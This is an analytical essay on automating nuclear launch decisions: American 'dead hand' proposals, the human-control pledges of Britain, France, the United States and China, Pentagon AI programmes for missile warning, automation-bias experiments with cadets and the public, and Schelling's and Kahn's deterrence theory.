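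The best case for automation is in a mid-1981 report. In one scenario, the attacks on American command posts came only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order in that time. The Reagan administration spent money on making the command system better able to survive and work under attack, though officials who read the report could have concluded instead that people were too slow.

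The declassified documents record an argument about how fast a president could respond. In 1975 even Henry Kissinger, who defended the usefulness of launch on warning, said that the command system could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Critics at the time sometimes wrote as though the Pentagon had already handed the launch decision to computers. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, subtitled "The Pentagon's Computer Game", quoted Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, who did not think "the fate of the world should depend on computers". Scoville had a point about the warning data, which came from computers that did malfunction.

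### The argument for an American dead hand

The public proposal came much later, from outside the government's planning staffs. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They expected hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, to arrive within about six minutes of launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected the attack. Deterrence would weaken if an enemy believed it could strike before the president responded.

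They considered three remedies before turning to automation. The United States could build forces better able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, which they called contrary to American values. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they too had little time to respond and might agree to arms control, but if one country refused, the result could be an arms race.

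The fourth option was an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how the United States should respond to various kinds of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would base its response on its own assessment of the threat.

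Despite the title, the AI system is closer to launch on warning, with the president's decision made in advance, than to a dead hand. Unlike Perimeter, it would act while the missiles were still in flight and the president might be alive, so a false alarm that would not have triggered Perimeter could start a war.

Lowther and McGiffin were also more hesitant in other parts of the article than its title suggests. They conceded that AI was "no panacea" and had failed many times. They noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can repeat a nuclear war to train a machine. They said their main concern was shrinking decision time, whichever option the country chose.

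O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that warning time was shrinking much. Russia's Avangard, a glider launched by a ballistic missile, can manoeuvre but is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so it gives a president more warning. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but noted that this danger has existed for decades. He also doubted that a machine could handle the information it would get in a crisis, because an enemy would be feeding false data to some sensors and destroying others, whereas a program playing Go always has the full position of the board.

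O'Brien's first objection is the more damaging, because the proposal has little purpose if presidents have about as much time as before. He admitted that his second also applies to people, since a president would see the same corrupted data. But a president can decide to wait, and a system built to save minutes would have to treat waiting as a failure. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, or sealed instructions aboard submarines, none of which needs a machine to decide anything.

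Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reported the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". In October, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He presented AI as one of four possible solutions and described a system "informed" by it, which is much milder than a system that detects, decides and directs. He still held that AI need not be perfect, since humans also make mistakes, and said that it would need layers of protection like those that have caught human errors. In March 2024, he and McGiffin published another article on the subject in War on the Rocks, arguing in its title that America needed a dead hand "more than ever". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, read both articles as calls for an American system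 to deter nuclear attack.

Lowther and McGiffin had designed courses on nuclear command for an Air Force centre, and the Air Force's Air University reposted their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, though this did not amount to adopting its proposal. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea in September 2019 and said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. His rejection carries particular weight because his job was to get the armed forces to use more AI. Anthony Cotton, as head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI must never make nuclear decisions.

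The Pentagon did take the shortage of time seriously. In June 2019, two months before the article, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the department, completed a restricted study of the problem, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). A government can also gain time through better warning, quicker conferences or forces that can wait, so the study is not evidence of interest in automatic launch. No budget line or official requirement for an American dead hand has come to light. Lowther and McGiffin, who would have had good reason to mention an American precedent, wrote that only the Soviet Union had pursued an automated command system for nuclear weapons.

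### Britain and France

The sealed instructions O'Brien mentions are a British practice. A new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of Britain's four nuclear-missile submarines, who opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The crew can physically launch the missiles without a code from shore, so they could still do so if the prime minister were killed.

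Like Perimeter, the letter lets a leader's wishes take effect after death, but no sensor triggers its opening. The commander must first try to make contact and conclude that the British government no longer exists, and can take days to do so while the submarine remains undetected. A mistaken sensor reading would therefore face considerable human doubt before it could lead to a launch.

Britain's pledge of "human political control" fits three of these choices fairly well, because a politician has made the decision and people carry it out. A letter that tells the commander to use his own judgement fits the word "political" less well. The British government presumably regards the prime minister's choice to delegate as political control, and it has given no sign that the pledge changed the letters. There is no public evidence that Britain ever studied automatic retaliation.

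France reserves the nuclear decision to the president, so the difficulty is who would decide if the president were killed or incapacitated. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over temporarily if the presidency falls vacant, and the government does so if the Senate's president cannot. If the president is alive but incapacitated, the Constitutional Council must first confirm the incapacity. This procedure suits an illness better than a missile attack, and France has not published how launch authority would pass in the first hour of a war.

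France's forces make that gap less dangerous. The country dismantled its land-based missiles in the 1990s and keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, so a successor would not have to act within minutes. From the late 1980s until 2001, it also operated aircraft that could relay human orders to the submarines if an attack had destroyed the transmitters on land. In March 2026, President Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states, according to Perry World House. Neither change involves letting a machine order a launch.

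### China

China's position is changing more than that of the other three. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. It generally stored warheads apart from their missiles and kept launch authority with the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi Jinping now chairs. This kept the risk of a hasty launch low but left the country exposed to a decapitation strike. There is no public evidence that China built a system like Perimeter in response.

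China has turned to launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military calls the policy "early warning counterstrike" and describes satellites that can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre a few minutes later. The report also says China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. Independent assessments agree that the force is growing quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 2026 survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, say China is on course to expand from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The purpose of the expansion is less certain, and Perry World House thinks a missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 underlined that uncertainty.

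Launching on warning is compatible with the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima, because a human still decides. China can also argue that it keeps its no-first-use promise, since the enemy has launched first, but if the warning is false, China will have started the war.

Of the four states, China is the most likely to want automatic retaliation one day. Very few people there hold authority, and a party that insists on controlling the army may be reluctant to delegate launch authority in advance. China is also putting more missiles in silos that an enemy can locate. The Soviet Union had similar problems in the 1970s. But China also has submarines and mobile missiles, and its work on a warning system is evidence that it wants its leaders to decide sooner, not that it wants to remove them from the decision.

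### Nuclear weapons without a crew

A human-control pledge might also limit how a weapon travels after launch. Ballistic and cruise missiles have always flown without crews, and nobody suggests that the pledges ban them. A bomber is different because its crew can still turn around. The National Security Council study from around 1960 described this as an important advantage over missiles. Under Eisenhower, instructions to the Atlantic Command required the commander to warn crewed forces on their way to retaliate "that they may be recalled prior to their arrival in the target area", according to *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

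The US Air Force designed its new bomber, the B-21, so that it might one day fly without a crew, but did not want to use that option for nuclear missions. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles, said that he liked having a person in the loop, particularly on an aircraft that also carried nuclear weapons. The service had reached this view before the 2022 pledge, as it had with the dead hand.

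The pledge might not have stopped the Air Force from having an uncrewed nuclear bomber if it had wanted one. A pilot on the ground could fly the aircraft and release the weapon, which would satisfy every version of the pledge. The wording would matter if the aircraft lost contact. Turning for home would raise no difficulty. If the bomber went on to attack under an order that a human had given for that mission, it would behave much like a cruise missile, and the American government could call this executing the president's decision. But if it had taken off without an attack order and treated the loss of contact as permission to strike, nobody would have decided on the attack after takeoff. That would resemble Perimeter on a small scale, and the pledges of all four states would probably rule it out.

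Russia has gone further with uncrewed delivery. Its Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean. O'Brien saw it as a weapon against coastal cities and ports, useless against headquarters in Nebraska. It could travel for a long time underwater, where communication is difficult, so it could not be recalled unless its makers gave it a way to receive the order. That makes an early or mistaken launch harder to undo than one by a bomber. Russia's statement about "decisive human involvement" would still permit Poseidon if a person ordered the launch. Russia would break such a promise only if it sent the torpedo out to wait and let it choose when to attack, and there is no public evidence of that.

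### What secrecy could hide

Pre-delegation shows that a government can keep such a secret for decades. Eisenhower authorised it in 1957, the first published references appeared in the early 1980s, and officials released the main documents only around the end of the century. Getting the Furtherance record released took another decade, including nine years of requests and appeals. Blair's study of the command system's vulnerability was so highly classified that the National Security Archive could not find a copy. Anyone relying on public documents in 1975 would have wrongly concluded that only the president could order retaliation.

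An automatic launch system is harder to hide than a written instruction in a safe because it needs sensors, links to the missiles, technicians and repeated tests. American intelligence tracked Perimeter's 1984 exercise, but the public learned its significance only in 1993, after people who had worked on the system talked. The contractors, test dates and annual numbers on alert are known for the American command rockets. If the United States had built an automatic trigger for them during the Cold War, somebody would very probably have mentioned it by now. An office could still have studied the idea and shelved it without the study becoming public.

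The finding is weaker for the present. A modern command system already gathers warning data and transmits orders digitally, so connecting the two might take mostly software and no new rockets that satellites could photograph. Officials have also become so cautious that, before one Furtherance release, reviewers blacked out the statement that the president controls the war plan, although the government had published it years earlier. Deleted passages are therefore poor evidence of a hidden automatic system.

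The finding is also better supported for some countries than for others. It is strongest for the United States, where historians have forced the release of much of the archive. For Britain and France, it rests more on their reliance on submarines, which gives them little reason to want a dead hand. The lack of evidence for a Chinese plan is only weak evidence that none exists, because China publishes neither budgets nor histories detailed enough to reveal one.

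The table uses the stages defined at the beginning, which run from an outsider's proposal to deployment. Its last column refers to each state's own pledge.

| State | Capability | Stage reached | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Command rockets | Deployed, 1963–1991 | No |
| United States | Launching missiles from aircraft | Deployed | No |
| United States | Pre-delegation | Deployed from the 1950s; present status unclear | Probably not |
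| United States | AI-run "dead hand" | Proposed by outsiders | Yes |
| United States | Uncrewed nuclear bomber | Technically possible; the Air Force preferred a crew | Only if it could attack without a human order |
| Britain | Letters of last resort | Deployed | No, though a letter leaving the choice to the commander fits poorly |
| Britain | Automatic retaliation | No known proposal or study | Yes |
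| France | Succession to the president's authority | In force; details secret | No |
| France | Automatic retaliation | No known proposal or study | Yes |
| China | Launch on warning | Funded and partly deployed | No |
| China | Automatic retaliation | No known plan, on thin evidence | Yes, under the Lima statement |
| Russia, for contrast | Poseidon | Funded and tested | Only if it could attack without a human order |

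## The AI uses in nuclear command that states do plan

No public evidence shows that any of the four pledging states planned a machine that would order retaliation. But the American armed forces are openly buying software for the steps that lead up to a launch order. In October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and strengthens deterrence. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes both statements.

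Neither commander explained how much of this software bears on a decision to launch. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and administration. The Congressional Research Service puts 2026 funding for the nuclear command's operations at $593.8 million and cites an estimate of $946 billion for American nuclear forces over ten years, but neither figure separates out AI spending.

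### What the Pentagon is buying

Early warning is the use closest to a launch decision. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the software judges whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it doesn't restrict this software. The 2022 joint paper also covers informing that decision, so it might forbid a version that discarded tracks before any officer could see them.

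The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants something more ambitious. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), it invited companies to propose software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must present new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It must also show its reasoning, its data sources and a confidence score. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) described the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence. The request covers missile threats generally, but a nuclear attack would be the most important threat such a system could detect.

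DIU wants two outputs, one for people and another that feeds directly into automated command systems. The alerts have to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in a fully automated process. Full automation may be meant for harmless tasks such as pointing another sensor at an object, where waiting for approval would waste time. If an American commander used the fully automated process to establish that a nuclear attack was under way, that would breach the promise to keep a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions, though the Lima statement would still permit it.

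In communications, Scharre and Depp mention using AI for the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system. No pledge forbids this, and few people would want one to. It becomes a problem only if the software can close a suspicious link without asking anybody, because it might block the president's order or a message that the alarm was false. Britain, France and the United States have promised to keep humans involved in executing a decision, which could cover blocking the order, and in "informing" it, which could cover blocking the message.

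Planning software is further along in conventional war. Collins (2026) reports on experiments called DASH in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. According to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the related Air Force team, AI systems in these experiments offered thousands of solutions to problems. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool that finds targets using software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

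Such tools could reach nuclear planning through a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services. The strategy has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI used mainly in the second. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. No pledge prohibits using a computer to draft nuclear options, provided that people review the drafts and the president chooses.

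Some uses, such as maintenance, raise no such questions. The Air Force keeps maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles in 60 disconnected systems and wants a single AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A pledge to keep all AI out of "nuclear operations" would ban this interface too, which is one reason governments avoid such broad wording.

Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that China and Russia, like the United States, are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command. China's new warning satellites would be an obvious source of data for such software, but no Chinese or Russian programme has been described in as much detail as DIU provides. Britain's 2022 pledge leaves room for AI in its strategic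 systems, but Britain and France have less need for speed because they rely on submarines.

The public record of an American dead hand consists only of proposals from outside the government. The American uses of AI in nuclear command are much further along. Some are funded, some are in service, and DIU's request is an official plan. A pledge that ruled them out would require the United States to give up work it is already doing or planning.

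### A launch decision, minute by minute

In a hypothetical case, a satellite mistakes reflected sunlight for several missile launches from Russia. The president would have eight minutes to decide, and the silo missiles would need five more to launch, based on flight and launch times from American sources.

| Minutes after the supposed launch | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
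| 0–2 | Matches the heat to known missile signatures and labels it an attack, with 95 per cent confidence | Duty officers see the label before they see the data |
| 2–6 | Adds intelligence reports of a Russian exercise and raises its confidence | Officers look for a reason to disagree and find none |
| 6–10 | Estimates the targets and ranks three responses | Staff bring the president into a conference |
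| 10–18 | Matches a faint radar echo to the track it already expects, and counts down to the loss of the silos | The president hears that radar has confirmed the attack, and chooses a response |
| 18–23 | Picks the radio links most likely to work | Staff check the president's code, and crews compare codes and turn their keys |
| 30 | Finds no explosions | Nobody can recall the missiles |

A person takes every step that the law reserves for a person. The president gives the order, which satisfies the Lima statement and probably the American promise of a human in the loop. Yet the software affects the result at least three times. It gives the officers a conclusion before they have formed their own. It interprets a weak echo in light of the satellite report, so one piece of evidence looks like two. If it ranks the responses by how many American missiles would survive, it puts waiting last.

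Better software would have ended the episode in the second minute by recognising sunlight. Operators could also use AI to spot a faulty sensor, as Agahi notes, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Whether AI belongs in warning therefore depends partly on how often each of these outcomes would occur. No one can measure that directly, because there is no data from a real nuclear attack.

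### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

The officers in the example might have resisted the label. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. In the opposite error, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten more rounds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm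 or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was described as well tested.

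These effects are modest, and they measure reliance on AI rather than error, since switching after correct advice is sensible. But the pattern suggests that people who know a little about AI may trust it more than beginners or experts do. Many senior politicians probably fall into that middle group.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured how often each group switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, using only rounds in which a careful participant could have seen the right answer. The survey group did so in 9.0 per cent of the rounds with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

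Those percentages understate the problem, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds. When it was wrong, the public followed its advice an estimated 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and views of AI. Even the cadets sometimes followed bad advice on a task where they could check it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is much less informative because the researchers counted everyone who did not switch, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in oneself. Such distrust is still a real danger. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified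 the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it.

### How far the results carry over

Training may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but so may other differences between the groups. The cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly and the public only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The two surveys were also three years apart, and only the public sample included people from outside the United States.

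Officers in a warning centre have more training than cadets, work in teams and rehearse false alarms. They also know that a real attack is extremely unlikely, whereas a participant in the experiment has no reason to think enemy aircraft are rare. These differences should make officers slower to accept an alarm, as Petrov was. But the participants could check the aircraft's wing and tail themselves. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion has nothing comparable to check, and a team whose members all look at the same screen may make the same mistake together.

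Reliable software could make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A warning system that had been right for ten years would give its operators little practice in disagreeing with it. The experiments tested only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission would matter for software that filters out missile tracks.

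Training also doesn't reach the person who makes the final decision in the United States. The president is a civilian politician who may have rehearsed the procedure rarely or never, so the public's results could be a better guide to the president's behaviour than the cadets'. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was also "probably not representative of the average military right now".

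An undergraduate thesis came closer to nuclear conditions by placing participants in a simulated crisis like Petrov's, with an AI system to support their decision. Its summary, *AI-nuclear integration*, reports evidence of automation bias, which supports the worry. But a survey cannot reproduce the fear of starting a war, and that fear might make people either more cautious or more eager to leave the responsibility to a machine.

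The experiments show that people sometimes make avoidable errors by following a machine, and suggest that training reduces the problem. They cannot show how often this would happen in nuclear warning, so it would be a mistake to use 8 per cent as the probability that an American officer would accept a false alarm.

### Does better software give people more time to think?

Supporters of AI in warning argue that it would give leaders the time and reliable information they lacked in past false alarms. Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures from earlier launches, and then with data from other sensors. As the amount of data grows, analysts may be unable to do this quickly enough in a crisis. If the software saved three minutes, a president with eight minutes would have eleven.

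But the president would get those minutes only if the government reserved them. Commanders could instead use them for more planning, or the armed forces could cut staff whose work the software did. Kahn and colleagues mention an American army corps in which twenty people using a targeting system called Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had needed more than two thousand. If a warning centre made similar cuts, it would lose some of the people in a position to doubt the machine.

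Critics think AI could lead people to follow the procedure for making a decision without really deciding. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that advice from language models threatens deliberation even when humans formally remain in the loop, because people defer to the advice, justify it afterwards and have less time to consider it. Kimball worries that commanders could receive an algorithm-generated list of responses that omits more imaginative ways out of a crisis.

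Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019, argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that letting AI speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe may be a greater risk than handing the weapons over to a machine. He also sees this risk in conventional intelligence and command systems, which supply much of the information around a nuclear decision and which a rule about nuclear command alone would not cover.

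The use of AI in conventional operations during the 2026 war against Iran gives this argument some support. The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Whatever part software played, the strike shows that human approval does not guarantee that anybody has checked the facts.

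The scripted American procedure that Blair criticised left little room for reflection even without machine learning, so AI could hardly reduce a president's deliberation much further. This weakens the comparison critics sometimes make between AI and an ideal president who reflects calmly on good evidence. But AI could remove the doubt of lower-ranking officers, who now compare satellite and radar data and can tell their superiors that something looks wrong.

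Their doubt matters because an official could truthfully call software 99 per cent accurate even if almost all the attacks it reported were false alarms. Suppose that only one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and that the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of real attacks and 99 per cent of false alarms. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will flag the one real attack and about 100 false ones, so an attack it reports has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

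A second system that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would wrongly confirm only about one of the 100 false alarms, so when both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about one half. If the two share software or training data, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second report adds almost no evidence. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Software that combines data from all the sensors can improve each reading while removing the independence that made the readings worth comparing. The better argument for AI in warning therefore supports several separate systems, with people who understand why the systems disagree.

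### Limits that would cost something

In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Kimball had suggested some in September, including technical talks between the nuclear powers about automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might keep an alert from a conventional targeting system out of the nuclear warning network until an officer released it.

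To accept firebreaks, the United States would have to give up part of its plan to integrate nuclear command with the rest of its forces, and the speed it expects from that integration. It would have to put a break in DIU's direct link between threat software and automated command systems. Firebreaks also carry a technical risk, because a block that stops a dangerous message could stop a vital one too. Russia and China would have to disclose something about how their own systems connect, or ask other countries to trust that their firebreaks exist.

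A government could also promise independent confirmation: it would not launch until two kinds of sensor had detected the attack, with no common software between them and a different team assessing each. The United States already comes close to this by comparing satellite and radar data, so the promise would mainly limit what the Pentagon could buy next. The Pentagon could still use AI with either kind of sensor, but not a single system that combined their data before people had seen each set separately. It would also have to accept that an enemy who disabled the radars could delay the response.

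A stricter version would require nuclear explosions as confirmation, as Perimeter's designers did, which would rule out launch on warning. The United States would risk losing the missiles in its silos, and China would lose much of the military benefit of the warning system it is now building. Britain and France would give up almost nothing. Kimball makes a similar proposal, that states move away from postures requiring prompt retaliation. A leader who could wait a day would not need an alert within five seconds, so most of the dispute over warning software would become less urgent.

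Governments could instead keep machine learning out of deciding whether an attack is under way. They would then have to do without products like Northrop's and perhaps tolerate more false tracks, which would undercut the safety the rule is meant to provide. A narrower rule would allow the software's output to count as evidence against an alarm but never for one. This would keep most of the benefit in cases like Petrov's, but the software might lead a country to dismiss a real attack. A country with missile submarines at sea could still have nuclear forces after such a mistake, while one that depended on its silos might not.

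Checking any of these limits would be difficult, though perhaps easier than inspecting a secret launch system. Perry World House notes that because much military AI has commercial origins, its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them. It also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so limits agreed now would apply while the systems were still being developed. The Pentagon would have to accept the limits before DIU's contractors had built the connections. At that stage it would be giving up plans and contracts rather than equipment its officers already relied on.

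## What deterrence theory says automatic retaliation is worth

A state that has pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons might later want automatic retaliation, even if it has never planned it. How much the state would then give up by keeping its pledge depends on how much automatic retaliation adds to deterrence. Theorists were working on that question around 1960, more than a decade before Soviet engineers began building Perimeter.

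### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, firing back saves none of the people who lived in them and may bring further strikes on whatever is left. A leader who then thinks only about consequences has good reason not to retaliate. An enemy who expects to face such a leader has less reason to fear attacking.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that it would not be crazy for a government to arrange matters so that it "had to carry out the threat", provided the enemy understood the arrangement and could control its own actions. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy knows that if it keeps advancing there will be a fight, and it has the last chance to avoid one.

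An automatic launch system commits a state to retaliation more firmly than orders to a general, who might have second thoughts. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. A computer would launch even when doing so was irrational, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account. They concede that people still have to design the system and switch it on, and might be able to override it. Their surveys of British politicians and citizens gave the theory some support, though not consistently.

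Schelling thought the difficulty with threatening automatic retaliation was getting the enemy to believe the threat. He thought Soviet leaders would expect Americans to reconsider and find a way to offer "one more chance". Announcing that retaliation will be automatic doesn't solve this problem. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling conceded that this might intimidate someone, but he wanted a deterrent that depended less on performance.

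A real machine would be more convincing than a chorus, but only if the enemy could be sure that nobody could switch it off, which is about as hard to prove as human control. Opening the system to inspection would also show the enemy how to disable it.

A commitment to retaliate automatically is worthless as a deterrent if it is secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, recalls in a piece carried by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that the Soviet leader in the film *Dr. Strangelove* installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it. The Soviet Union did much the same with Perimeter, which can't have worked as a commitment aimed at Washington while it was secret. Supporters of the automatic mode that the Soviet leadership turned down in the 1980s did mean to announce it, so they evidently understood the argument for commitment.

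Perimeter addressed the ability to retaliate more than the will to do so, and a threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland may need little added credibility. Schelling considered threats to defend one's own country believable almost without effort. He thought the hard cases were abroad, where an enemy might doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for France. He mentions French commentators who wanted to put France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control, so that Moscow would believe France would retaliate even if doing so exposed it to destruction. They proposed a law rather than a machine, and nothing in his account suggests that the French government adopted the idea. Still, the proposal shows that pressure for automatic commitment is likely to come from states that promise to use nuclear weapons on behalf of others, because they have more to gain from binding themselves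 in advance than states that protect only themselves.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the logic to its extreme in a 1960 book. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device that could kill everyone on Earth. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there, a computer would set it off. According to a Hudson Institute summary, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable; his machine does very well on the first four.

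Kahn rejected the machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving leaders the switch instead of a computer would not help enough, he argued, since no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. The Soviet Union would also rush to build its own machine. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy almost to the point of surrender, than build the machine.

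Kahn had been wary of discussing the idea in case "some colonel" turned it into an official requirement, but he was surprised to find that everyone rejected it. Their reaction is useful evidence of what Americans close to nuclear planning wanted in 1960, but it is limited because the device would have killed their own population. They might have felt differently about launching ordinary missiles automatically.

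Perimeter is closer to another of Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would make mutual destruction automatic if deterrence failed. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, but it worried him more in one respect, because some people no longer found it bizarre. His complaint about control fully applies to a version of Perimeter without officers. The race he predicted did not happen, perhaps because the Americans learned so little about Perimeter during the Cold War.

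### How certain does retaliation have to be?

Kahn's machine makes retaliation certain, but deterrence may not require certainty. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would respond to a limited attack with all-out war. It can still raise the risk of such a war, for instance by putting its forces on alert or fighting on a small scale, and the enemy then has to consider that accidents or panic on either side could start one. If the enemy ignores a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

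Schelling put this into a simple model. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if it defies a threat and goes unpunished, loses X if it is punished, and gets 0 if it complies. The attacker does better to comply once the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). If X is 99, an invented figure for how bad destruction would be, any probability above 1 in 100 is enough to deter the attacker.

Valery Yarynich could not say whether he would have pressed the button in Perimeter's bunker. An American planner who knew that could not have counted on him to refuse. In this example, even a 90 per cent chance of refusal would have left ten times the risk of retaliation needed to deter an attack. Before Perimeter, a successful decapitation strike might have brought the chance of a large retaliation close to zero. Most of the deterrent value therefore comes from making sure that somebody can still launch, and removing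 that person to make a semi-automatic system fully automatic adds comparatively little.

The argument is weaker when the attacker is desperate. If its leaders believe war is coming anyway, they may rate an unpunished first strike 50 points better than holding back, and being destroyed in retaliation 50 points worse. Only a probability of retaliation above one half would then deter them, so it would matter if they doubted that the officers in the bunker would launch.

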